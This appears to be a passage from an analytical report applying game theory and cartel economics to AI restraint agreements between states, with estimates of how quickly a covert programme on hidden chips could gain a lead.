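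They also describe the extreme case. Any game played only once can be rewritten as a stochastic game with two positions, one of which the players can never leave. A threshold lead has a similar effect on a restraint agreement. Once one side crosses the threshold, there are no later rounds in which to reward or punish it, so the decision to cross resembles a move in a game played only once.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto show that the folk theorem still holds for irreducible games when the evidence of cheating is noisy, provided the evidence can distinguish one player's cheating from another's. However, the players must all see the same evidence, as in Green and Porter's cartel.

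Patience also has to be measured against the speed at which positions change. In earlier folk theorems for stochastic games, players become more patient while the position keeps changing at the same pace per round, so any advantage passes quickly from their point of view. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, shorten the rounds while keeping the discount rate and the rate of change per year fixed. They still prove a folk theorem, but they have to redefine which payoffs are achievable. Reacting faster is therefore different from being more patient. In the formula for a decaying lead, governments that meet every week instead of every year do not change λ/r, though they may well shorten L.

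In a second paper, *Collusion, Discounting and Dynamic-Games*, Dutta (1995) found no direct link between patience and the best joint outcomes once actions affect later positions, contrary to the common belief that only patient players can sustain those outcomes. In some games arbitrarily close to an ordinary repeated game, impatience makes collusion easier. He also identified a class of games in which anything that less patient players can sustain remains sustainable when they become more patient. The model of a capability lead follows this rule if the lead decays and the agreement would otherwise last, but breaks it if the lead is permanent and the agreement is fragile.

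A lead can also remove the threat that enforces an agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, observe that repeated-game models of arms races leave out stocks of weapons or knowledge that persist. In their model, two players accumulate knowledge and compete to reach a milestone first. If the leader offers to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard refuses because it can foresee that the payments will stop once it is too far behind to race effectively. Sharing some technology can work instead, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. When the prize for being first is large, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

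### Rivals who can eliminate each other

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, shows how thoroughly patience can fail to sustain cooperation when one side can remove the other for good. In his model, firms could share a market at high prices, but any of them can start a price war that lasts until it or its rivals go bankrupt. He cites the contest for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. At one point the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner. The rival Exchange Line, which had far fewer resources, collapsed.

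In the model, the firms' finances improve and worsen over time, partly by chance. Suppose two firms together earn as much by colluding as a monopolist would. The firm with stronger finances has a better than even chance of surviving a price war, and the survivor keeps the whole market. Very patient firms care little about the losses during the war, so whichever is stronger will insist on more than half of all future profit. If they kept colluding, each would eventually be the stronger one, and their demands would add up to more than the total. The firm that is ahead can foresee this, so it attacks before it loses its advantage. The weaker firm would promise it a larger share, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it became the stronger one. Wiseman proves that when the firms are patient enough, a price war starts almost at once and continues until at most one firm is left.

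Less patient firms may be able to collude, since they care more about the losses during the war. Collusion also survives when sharing the market is profitable enough. Two firms at opposite ends of a street, each selling to its nearest customers, can together earn twice what either could earn alone, so even a firm certain to win a war would earn no more than it does by sharing. If together they could earn one and a half times what a lone survivor earns, a firm would need a better than 75% chance of winning for a war to be worthwhile. The corresponding case for two states is one where W is no greater than C, for instance because the leaders fear that they could not control the system that would bring them victory.

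The price-war result also depends on the firms' relative strength continuing to change. Patient firms could collude if it stayed fixed even when one of them cheated. Wiseman's firms fight in the open and might lose, while a covert programme can build its advantage before the other side knows a contest has begun. A 1997 model by Kawakami and Yoshida, which Wiseman describes, is a closer match. In it, the first firm to undercut its rival is certain to win the price war, and collusion is impossible if the firms are patient enough relative to the length of the war.

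### When cooperation is the part that nobody can undo

Irreversible actions do not always prevent patient players from cooperating. In *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, Lockwood and Thomas (2002) study two players who choose a level of cooperation in each period and can raise it later but never lower it. Each player benefits from the other's cooperation and loses from its own. One of their examples is disarmament, because complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once destroyed.

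A player in this game can punish a cheat only by refusing to cooperate further, because it cannot withdraw cooperation it has already given. A player that had given everything would have nothing left to withhold, so the two never move to full cooperation in one step. In one worked example, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and the best level for both is 1. If each period counts for 80% as much as the one before, the most cooperative path starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. At 0.8 each player would earn 0.48 a period, compared with 0.50 at full cooperation. As the players become more patient, this limit rises towards 1.

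Cheating brings a lasting gain here too. A player that skips its next increase in cooperation saves the cost of it in every later period, and still benefits from the increase its partner has just made. Patience still sustains cooperation because the players can divide it into steps so small that skipping one gains very little, and patient players are willing to take many of them. A state's patience doesn't shrink a covert lead in this way, because the size of the lead depends on how fast the programme works and how long the other side takes to notice it.

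Lockwood and Thomas also consider players who can take back a small percentage of their cooperation in each period. This makes cheating more tempting but also makes punishment harsher, and the second effect is stronger when reversibility is small. If the players are patient enough, any degree of reversibility allows them to cooperate fully at once. If their discount rate is fixed, they still build up cooperation step by step when reversibility is small. Lead decay has a similar effect on secret training. If the agreement would otherwise last, any decay lets a sufficiently patient state tolerate any given lag. At a discount rate of 5%, though, a lead that takes ten years to halve lengthens the longest tolerable lag only from 8 months to 19.

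## What cartels that build capacity show

Members of some cartels can also gain lasting advantages by cheating. A cement maker that secretly adds a kiln still owns it when a price war begins, and a chip maker that sells more than its agreed share gets better at making chips. Plant and know-how are the closest equivalents in a cartel to a state's compute and research progress. Economists have modelled both since the 1980s, and some of their results are the opposite of what the simpler cartel condition suggests.

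### Why colluding firms keep plant they do not use

A firm's capacity is the most it can produce in a given period. Idle capacity makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that undercuts its rivals can serve more of their customers at once. It also makes a firm better at punishing cheaters, because the firm can flood the market in response.

In *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, a 1981 working paper published in 1985, Brock and Scheinkman worked out which effect is stronger. They assumed identical firms that see one another's past prices, a constant cost per unit up to each firm's capacity, and sales that fall in a straight line as the price rises. In their model, if any firm departs from the agreed price, all the firms compete from then on.

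Suppose the firms in a cartel can together produce only slightly more than a monopolist would sell. A firm can cheat by running its few idle machines and selling the extra output at the monopoly price. The others can retaliate only by running at full capacity, which they almost do already, so the price hardly falls. The cheater's gain grows in proportion to the spare capacity, but its loss from retaliation grows with the square of it. When spare capacity is small, the loss is tiny compared with the gain, and only extremely patient firms would keep to the agreement.

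With two firms, extra capacity makes collusion easier until each firm could supply everything that buyers would take if the price equalled cost. If each can supply a third of that amount, a model of such cartels implies that firms can sustain the monopoly price at discount rates of up to 33% a period, where a period is the time rivals take to react. The limit rises to 50% if each can supply half, and to 100% if each can supply it all. With ten firms, the limit peaks at 90% and then drops to 11% when each firm can supply half or more, because a cheater can take customers from nine others. Fabra's *Collusion with Capacity Constraints* adds that firms with little capacity find it harder to collude in a boom, when they are all so close to full capacity that a price war would cost them little.

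Brock and Scheinkman took each firm's capacity as given. Benoit and Krishna (1987), in *Dynamic Duopoly*, let two firms choose it. When capacity is hard to change, the firms generally hold idle capacity to enforce collusion, and its cost keeps their profits below the monopoly level. When capacity is flexible, they may be able to reach that level. Davidson and Deneckere (1986), in *Excess Capacity and Collusion*, assumed that firms fix their capacity once, at the start, and cannot collude over it. The firms then charge the highest price that the threat of a permanent price war can support. They hold idle capacity in every outcome except those that match one-off competition in quantities, and less collusion always comes with less idle capacity.

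Osborne and Pitchik (1987) argue in *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity* that firms also have a bargaining motive to hold idle plant, because it makes their threats more damaging and so helps them win better terms from the cartel. Firms that agree on price may therefore keep competing in capacity, and two states that limited only training runs could likewise keep competing to own chips.

*Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* disputes the claim that idle capacity strengthens a cartel, because the models behind it cover only whether a member would cheat, not whether a firm would want to belong at all. When both are included, large cartels do not survive periods of high excess capacity, and idle capacity is associated with lower prices. This objection is weaker for a two-party agreement, because a firm that leaves a large cartel can profit from the high prices that the remaining members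 maintain, while a state that leaves a two-party agreement ends it.

### Why rivals need similar strength

Retaliation also depends on how capacity is divided. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, studied firms with unequal and fixed capacities. In their model, each buyer wants one unit, all buyers will pay up to the same price, and everyone sees the firms' prices. When the largest firm's rivals cannot serve the whole market, collusion is hardest to sustain for that firm, because some customers must buy from it even in the fiercest price war.

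If the smaller of two firms cannot supply the whole market, the firms can hold the monopoly price only if they value a dollar of profit next period at no less than a certain fraction of a dollar now. That fraction is the larger firm's capacity divided by the total, with each firm's capacity capped at the size of the market. For two equal firms it is a half, so they can hold the price at a discount rate of up to 100% a period. If the larger firm can supply everybody and the smaller one only about a third of buyers, the fraction is three quarters and the highest rate is 33%. If firms observe prices only every five periods, these limits drop to about 15% and 6% a period.

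Compte and colleagues applied this to Nestlé's 1992 bid for Perrier, its larger rival in French bottled water. By their estimates, the merged company could have supplied the whole market, and its main remaining competitor, BSN, only about a third. Nestlé planned to sell BSN one of Perrier's main springs, Volvic, which would have left two companies that could each supply the whole market. The European Commission worried about a dominant company without the sale and collusion between the two companies after it, and approved the deal only after Nestlé promised to sell additional capacity to a third company. In the model, the merger would have made collusion hardest without the Volvic sale, because BSN could not have retaliated on any large scale, and easiest with the sale.

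By the same logic, a restraint agreement will probably be harder to maintain between a state with plentiful compute and a state with little, even if each can see everything the other does, because the stronger state has less to fear if the other resumes racing.

### A secret kiln and a secret discount

A small example shows how much a cheater can gain by secretly building capacity. Two cement makers serve 100 customers a year. Each customer buys one shipment and will pay up to $1 million for it, and production costs nothing. Each firm can supply 60 shipments a year, but under their agreement each sells 50 at the full price and earns $50 million.

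Each firm earns an average of $40 million a year in a price war, according to the formulas from Compte and colleagues. A firm can always charge the full price to the 40 customers its rival lacks the capacity to serve, so no punishment can push its earnings below that amount. Lambson (1987) found in *Optimal Penal Codes in Price-setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* that credible punishments can push firms' earnings down to such a minimum.

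A firm that cheated by secretly charging slightly less would sell 60 shipments and earn $60 million a year until its rival noticed. Its yearly gain before discovery equals its yearly loss afterwards, as in the earlier cartel example, so at a 5% discount rate the agreement can again survive a detection lag of 14 years.

The firm could instead keep charging the agreed price and secretly add capacity for 10 more shipments in each of three years, until it could supply 90. The table compares the two kinds of cheating, assuming the new plant costs nothing.

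| What the firm does | Yearly profit, $ million | Value today at 5%, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 50 for ever | 1,000 |
| Cuts prices, caught after 3 years | 60 for 3 years, then 40 | 856 |
| Builds for 3 years, caught before using the plant | 50 for 3 years, then 40 | 828 |
| Cuts prices, caught after 5 years | 60 for 5 years, then 40 | 888 |
| Builds for 3 years, undercuts for 2, then caught | 50 for 3 years, 90 for 2, then 40 | 910 |

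The builder does worse than the price cutter if its rival finds the new plant before it makes a sale. It does better if it has two years to use the plant, though honesty is more profitable than any kind of cheating in the table. Once the plant exists, the agreement is much more fragile. Undercutting now brings in 90 a year, so the longest lag the agreement can tolerate falls from 14 years to about four and a half. The firms could raise that to about ten years by agreeing to give the bigger one 60 customers, but only if the rival knew about the plant.

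The builder's profit in the price war stays at 40 however much it builds, because it depends only on the rival's capacity. The rival's profit falls from 40 to about 27, since a bigger opponent drives prices lower. The price war therefore punishes the builder as much as it would have without the new plant. In the earlier model of a capability lead, by contrast, every month of secret work raised what the violator would earn after discovery. Secret capacity also accumulates, but in this example it earns the firm extra money only while the firm can use it to undercut its rival.

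### Know-how that comes from selling

Research progress is more like a firm's accumulated experience than its factories and equipment. Many manufacturers' costs fall as their total past output rises, which economists call learning by doing. A firm that cheats by taking its rivals' customers would learn faster than those rivals and keep the cost advantage afterwards, so one might expect learning to make cartels unstable.

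Mookherjee and Ray (1991), in *Collusive Market Structure Under Learning-By-Doing and Increasing Returns*, model a fixed number of firms that set prices over an unlimited future and share the market. They found that learning by doing does not reduce the firms' ability to collude, but that increasing returns within a period always do, meaning that a firm's unit costs are lower when it produces more at that moment. A likely reason is that increasing returns cut the cheater's costs just as it captures the market, while the savings from learning arrive later, when a price war may already have removed the profit.

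Asmat (2016) takes the opposite view in *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, a study of the cartel in DRAM, a common type of computer memory. Asmat expects firms to find it harder to collude on a new generation of chips, while they are still learning fast, because a firm that defects also lowers its future costs. The two views differ over how much a defector can still earn from its lower costs after the others respond. Producers of LCD panels and several kinds of memory chip have fixed prices, so rapid learning does not rule out collusion.

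Even if Mookherjee and Ray are right about firms, their result does not apply to secret AI research. In their model, a firm that cheats learns by selling, and each extra sale takes a customer from a rival that can retaliate, but a laboratory in a covert programme learns by running experiments, which take nothing from the other state.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Chips resemble factories in the ways that matter for retaliation. A state must buy, house and power them, and it can keep them in reserve until it needs to race. But a firm that can already supply every customer gains nothing from doubling its capacity, which is why Compte and colleagues ignore any capacity beyond the size of the market. The usefulness of compute has no such obvious limit. A training cluster also leaves weights and methods behind when it stops running, whereas a kiln leaves only the cement it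 has made. Better algorithms act like extra capacity, but inspectors cannot count them.

The comparison between wear and lead decay is weaker. Plant wears out for both firms whatever the rival does, but the decay of a capability lead depends partly on the other state's efforts and on how well the violator keeps its secrets. Fading know-how also helps only if it narrows the gap between the two states, which it may not do. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2007) modelled firms that learn by producing and forget over time, and found that the combination can lead to aggressive pricing and market dominance, which learning alone cannot.

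A sharper difference between the two cases is how visible the cheating is. The models of capacity generally assume that firms see each other's prices, and Brock and Scheinkman note that rivals can easily observe and punish a price cut but not other kinds of competition, such as the quality of service. In the cement example, a builder that uses its new plant sells 90 shipments and leaves its rival with 10 customers instead of 50. The rival would almost certainly notice, whereas secret training causes the other state no loss it can measure.

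The last difference is whether the injured party can still retaliate. The cement maker's price-war profit is 100 minus its rival's capacity. If the rival's capacity fell from 60 to below 50, a price war would pay the cheater more than the agreement did, so the threat of one would no longer deter cheating. Building kilns cannot reduce a rival's capacity, but a sufficiently advanced AI system might help its owner disable the other side's data centres or weapons. In *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, Fershtman and Pakes (2000) modelled firms that can invest and leave the market, and found collusion hard to sustain when one firm falls behind. A firm close to leaving has little to lose by cheating, and its competitors gain by pushing it out. A state whose rival is gaining a decisive strategic advantage could lose more than a firm forced out of its market.

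### Whether spare compute would steady an agreement

The cartel results are an argument for letting both states keep compute that they do not use for frontier training. A state with idle chips could restart its own programme soon after finding a breach, without waiting for new data centres. It could catch up sooner, so the violator's lead would be worth less. Two states with large, similar reserves would resemble Nestlé and BSN after the Volvic sale, each able to respond to the other at full scale.

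The argument against holding a reserve of chips is that a state could also use them to cheat. If it can divert the reserve to secret work, it reaches any given lead sooner, and its rival has less time to find out.

In the lead model from the previous section, the longest tolerable lag was 63 months at a 5% discount rate, with each month of secret work gaining a month of lead and the lead halving every two years. If both states hold enough spare compute to double the speed of a covert programme and the speed at which the injured state closes the gap, the limit becomes 59 months, so the two effects almost cancel. If the lead never decays, there is no catching up to accelerate, and the limit halves from eight months to four. If the contest ends when the lead reaches a certain size, breakout time also halves, and a faster response helps only if it arrives before the lead reaches that size.

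Spare capacity looks more stabilising in cartel theory than it does here because the firms can usually see one another's prices and survive a price war. It would also be more stabilising here if inspectors could keep the reserve out of secret work but leave it ready for retaliation. The injured state would still catch up twice as fast, but the covert programme would gain no speed, so the limit would rise from 63 months to 119.

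## Estimating how far a hidden programme could get

In the model of a capability lead, each month of secret work adds a month to the lead. A real covert programme would have far fewer chips than open research, so its lead would probably grow more slowly. To estimate how slowly, an assessor needs to know how many chips the state can hide, how fast research goes with that many, how much progress leaks in from outside, and how advanced AI already is when the agreement begins.

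### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which a small group of forecasters released in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. The group estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute out of this system if it ran a competent diversion effort that began a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that the United States also does its part competently. It covers what China could hide "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", so the United States might still strongly suspect a programme of this size.

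The range is small because most chips are hard to hide. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author helped write the plan, says that most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, and that inspectors could trace the rest through the sales records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. The post puts the share they could trace at 98.5%.

Members of the group have also quoted other figures. The table compares them all with a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, the plan's figure for the start of 2029.

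| Figure | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Hidden stock assumed in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| One author's median for a Chinese project | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Median before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if inspectors trace 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million |

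These figures differ by a factor of 15 but mostly fit together. The 98.5% leaves 1.5%, almost the same as the high end of the range, so it describes something close to the worst case. The median of 1.5 million would match 0.5% exactly if the world had 300 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's earlier *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million by December 2027, growing 2.25 times a year, which implies about 240 million by the start of 2029. The 500,000 may allow for chips that inspectors find later, though it is presented only as an assumption. One author thinks a secret American project could divert a similar share, but the group has studied that case less closely.

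Chip smuggling into China gives an independent check, because the United States has tried to keep advanced chips out of the country since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reached the figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected schemes. Its central guess was that about a quarter of diverted compute had come to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated sales inside China from the number of vendors and the volume each handled, which gave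 700,000. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The smuggled share is twice the high end of the AI Futures Project's range, partly because the smugglers faced export controls, while a diverter under the plan would face inspectors inside its own country. Selling restricted chips is also legal within China, so the trade there could be fairly open. But 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 0.3% of the 2029 stock, well inside the range.

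Smuggled chips are also hard to trace, because sales records identify only the first buyer. In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed it on to China. If smugglers really supplied a third of China's compute, inspectors would start with many chips whose records end at a middleman.

A state could also start preparing more than a year ahead. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted chip components before export controls took effect. Negotiations for a restraint agreement would give both governments similar notice.

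Even a small share of the 2029 stock would be a lot of compute by recent standards. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which works out at two to three million H100-equivalents. A hidden stock of 500,000 would be around a fifth of that. It could perform 10^24 operations, the limit Scher and colleagues proposed for a single training run, in about half an hour.

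### What fewer chips do to the speed of research

Research elasticity describes how much the pace of research changes with the amount of compute. If the pace is proportional to compute raised to the power β, then β is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a programme with half the chips works at half the speed, while at 0 the number of chips makes no difference. The true value should lie in between, because researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments more carefully.

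Suppose that half of the 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research and that a covert programme has 500,000, or 1/200 as much compute. If the pace of research scales with the square root of compute (an elasticity of one half), the programme moves at about one fourteenth of the pace of open research with no restrictions.

The AI Futures Project thinks chips matter more than this. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go six times slower with a tenth of the research compute. Its 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times slower. A sixfold slowdown corresponds to an elasticity of 0.78, and the range corresponds to elasticities of 0.54 to 0.90. The table shows how many times slower a hidden programme would be than unrestricted open research.

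| Hidden H100-equivalents | Elasticity 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6 | 22 | 127 | 269 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 14 | 62 | 118 |
| 1.5 million | 3.5 | 8 | 26 | 44 |
| 2.8 million | 3 | 6 | 16 | 25 |

Each entry is also the number of years the programme would need to do one year of unrestricted work. With 500,000 chips, it would need 14 years at an elasticity of one half and 62 years at the group's central guess. Uncertainty about the elasticity therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the number of chips.

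The central guess is probably high because the group has in mind a time when AI systems do most of the research. A laboratory that loses its chips today still has its staff, but once the researchers are AI systems, losing chips means losing both researchers and experiments. The figure also describes a tenfold cut, so applying it to a 200-fold cut is a large extrapolation. If some discoveries require experiments above a certain size, a small programme might never make them.

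There are also reasons to expect a lower elasticity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first systems able to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically better ones within months, even with no additional compute. It finds plausible ways around two obstacles, the limit on how many experiments can run at once and the months it takes to train each new generation. This is partly because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

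If such an explosion took six months on 100 million chips, it would take about seven years on 500,000 at an elasticity of 0.5, because every stage would slow by the same factor. At 0.78 it would take 31 years. If Forethought's workarounds reduced the elasticity to 0.3, it would take about two and a half years.

Much also depends on how well researchers can divide the work into tasks that run in parallel. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a critical and overlooked parameter in forecasts of runaway progress. If the work divides poorly, a rival with 200 times the chips would be unable to make good use of many of them, and the hidden programme would be at less of a disadvantage.

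In the earlier example of a lead that never fades, cheating became worthwhile after eight months of secret work at full speed. At one fourteenth of that speed, that would take more than nine years.

### Cheaper chips and better methods

The nine-year estimate is for a hidden programme that never gets faster. But the programme's own discoveries would let it do more with the same chips, and it might replace old chips with better ones. Both would raise its effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by how much work each one does with current methods.

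The next table shows how long a programme that starts with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take to gain the eight months of lead, for different growth rates in its effective compute.

| Effective compute of the hidden programme | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.4 years | 42 years |
| Doubles every two years | 5.6 years | 9.3 years |
| Doubles every year | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |

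A high elasticity slows the programme at the start but makes each later doubling worth more. When effective compute doubles every year, the difference between the two columns shrinks from more than 30 years to less than two. An assessor who knows only how many chips a state has hidden could therefore badly overestimate the time available.

As training takes less compute, a hidden cluster can also complete runs that were once too large for it. If training a dangerous system took 16 million H100s a full year with the methods available at the start of the deal, a hidden cluster of 500,000 would need 32 years. If better methods halved the requirement every year, the programme could wait five years and then finish the run in one. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few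 supercomputers. This is one reason the blog thinks a pause should have a plan for what happens within a few decades.

Under Plan A the visible stock of chips would also keep growing. This would shrink the hidden programme's share of world compute and give the other side more chips to use in catching up, but it wouldn't slow the programme itself.

### What leaks in from lawful research

A covert programme doesn't have to discover everything itself. If the agreement lets some research continue, the programme can read whatever lawful laboratories publish, and its spies may steal some of the rest. One of the plan's authors has estimated how much progress would reach the programme in usable form under three arrangements for sharing research.

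- With public training code and algorithms, 38%.
- With inspectors who see the code in isolation and pass on only agreed safety information, 24%.
- With inspectors who pass on almost nothing, 7%.

The estimates attribute half of all progress to algorithms and data and half to training compute. In the most open arrangement, 67% of the progress from algorithms and data leaks. The published table labels that 67% as the share "defended", but the totals add up only if it is the share that leaks. A covert programme would obtain the progress from compute by stealing model weights, since a stolen model already contains the benefit of its training compute. The author expects 10% of this progress to leak in the most open arrangement, 1% in the middle one and 0.1% in the most closed.

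Leaks keep a covert programme close behind lawful research, but they cannot put it ahead, because the lawful laboratories already have everything that leaks. To take the lead, a programme's own research must outpace the part of lawful progress that it doesn't receive. Let c be the programme's own speed, p the speed of lawful research and s the share that leaks, with both speeds measured as fractions of unrestricted research. The programme gains ground when

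c > (1 − s)p.

With 500,000 chips and an elasticity of one half, c is about 7%. If 38% of lawful progress leaks to the hidden programme, the programme gains ground only if lawful research runs at less than about 11% of its unrestricted speed. If 7% leaks, the threshold is just under 8%. At an elasticity of 0.78, the two thresholds fall to 2.6% and 1.7%.

For example, suppose an agreement slows lawful research to a fifth of its unrestricted speed. In ten years, lawful researchers make two years' worth of progress. The covert programme makes about eight and a half months' worth itself and gains about nine more through leaks, so it ends six months behind. If the agreement slows lawful research to a tenth, the programme ends about a month ahead. Under a complete halt, nothing new leaks, but any secret progress puts the programme ahead.

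The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario at the centre of Plan A, lets lawful research continue because a hidden programme could gain more ground under a global halt. According to the scenario, 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage over rivals who are still advancing. But it suggests that a decade of secret work during a halt might make algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient, so that the same chips could do the work of one to ten million. That might bring the programme within a few years of automating AI research. A reader of the scenario replied that governments serious enough to dismantle the chip industry would probably not try to cheat.

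Leaks also matter if an agreement caps how capable a system may be. Lawful laboratories might know how to build a stronger system but be barred from building it, while a covert programme could use the same published methods to go further. It could also try distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a better one. The AI Futures Project's open problems include finding better limits on the gains from distillation and learning early whether anyone can reliably prevent the theft of model weights.

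### How far ahead the starting line is

A secret Chinese programme with 500,000 chips might start six months behind the frontier, going by Scher and colleagues' guess about Chinese companies. At an elasticity of one half, it would need seven years to close that gap, though public research would close much of it sooner. A secret American programme, or one built around a stolen American model, could start at the frontier.

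The timing of the deal matters more. In *AI 2040* it takes effect about a year before AI systems can take over a leading laboratory's coding, and one of its authors says the risk from covert projects grows much worse if the deal comes at that point or later. If unrestricted research would need two more years to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a hidden programme with 500,000 chips would need 28 years at an elasticity of one half. If a late deal left only three months of unrestricted work to do, the same programme would need three and a half years, or about 16 years at an elasticity of 0.78.

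A late deal also lets a covert programme start with AI systems that can do much of the research themselves. If a government waits for clearer evidence of danger before agreeing to restraint, the other side's hidden programme may have less work left to do.

### More than a decade, with a one-in-five risk

A hidden project would usually be too slow, according to the plan. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that a state with 1.5% of world compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to go through an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a written summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large, declarable data centres, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

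One author nevertheless puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20% over the first ten years. This is an overall judgement rather than a calculated figure. It is lower than the group's 50% estimate that the deal will break down or badly degrade over the same period.

The risk can be one in five even though the typical time is more than a decade, because the inputs are very uncertain. Over ten years, a state with 2.8 million hidden chips would do the equivalent of 20 months of unrestricted research if the elasticity were one half, but only seven months if it were 0.78. With 200,000 chips and an elasticity of 0.9, it would do less than two weeks' worth. A covert programme would therefore be harmless in many cases and dangerous in a few, and the other side would not know in advance which it faced.

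The paper also relies on new tools, such as lie detectors and AI auditing that protects secrets, which it predicts will make both sides confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without those tools, a state would rely for longer on a covert programme's slow progress.

### What could make a hidden programme faster or slower

A covert programme can ignore the rules on methods as well as those on chips. Plan A would ban some efficient but risky techniques, such as letting a model reason in internal codes that people cannot read, and lawful laboratories would use extra compute to make up the difference. A reader of the AI Futures Project asked what would stop a secret project from recreating the banned methods. If the lawful methods are ten times less efficient, the hidden 500,000 chips would do the work of 5 million lawful ones. At an elasticity of one half, the programme would then be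 four or five times slower than lawful research, instead of 14 times slower. At 0.78, it would be about ten times slower.

A completely new approach that needed little compute would be a bigger surprise. Some readers of *AI 2040* think that researchers will probably find one if they can keep publishing freely, and that limits on large data centres would then achieve little. Another reader estimated, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The AI Futures Project hopes that regulators can steer research towards methods that work only at large scale, which would help lawful laboratories more than hidden ones. Keeping discoveries out of the public domain might not solve the problem. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that if officials from both governments sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn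 of an efficient method, and they are the two parties best placed to use it in secret.

Hidden hardware also wears out. One critic of the plan believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project that takes more than a decade would have to replace all its chips at least once while auditors watched the factories. A short enough project would avoid this, so wear protects an agreement most against programmes that are already slow.

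A hidden programme that finished a powerful model might still have too few chips to run many copies of it. A cluster of 500,000 H100s could run 50,000 copies of a model that needs ten chips per copy, but only 500 copies of one that needs a thousand. The programme would also have to stop or slow its research while it ran the copies. If it needed robots and factories to turn the model's plans into military power, building them on a large scale could expose the programme.

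A cheating state might not need to run its model on hidden chips for long. A critic of Plan A worries that a state could use a secretly built model to plan the seizure of a small share of the visible data centres, then run the model there and connect it to an economy already full of robots. Two per cent of 200 million chips is 4 million, eight times the hidden stock. A state could gain that much computing power in days if it already had the model and could seize the buildings.

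## Judging how long the lead would last and what it is worth

A secret lead outweighs the loss of the agreement only if the state keeps the lead or uses it quickly. In the lead model with a 5% discount rate, the longest tolerable detection lag was eight months if the lead never faded and 119 months if it halved every year. Both rates of decay were assumptions. The closest real-world evidence comes from the commercial AI race, where some developers have stayed a few months behind the leaders for years.

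### How far behind the followers run

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their models closed and sell access to them. Epoch AI compared the two kinds of model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using a score that combines many benchmarks. On average, the best open-weight model matched the best closed model of four months earlier. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

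Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better, and a stricter test lengthens the lag to six months. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight private ones, which developers have had less chance to train for. The private figure may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside hosting firms that sometimes degrade them. The lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 matched the scores OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 4.3 months earlier, and has grown since.

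With a lag of four months, each new ability stays exclusive for about that long, but the lead can last longer because the leaders use the time to build something better. In a June snapshot from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

Suppose part of a covert lead persists like this and the rest halves every year. The table shows the longest tolerable lag at a 5% discount rate, with the other values as before.

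| Part of the lead that never fades | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| None | 119 months |
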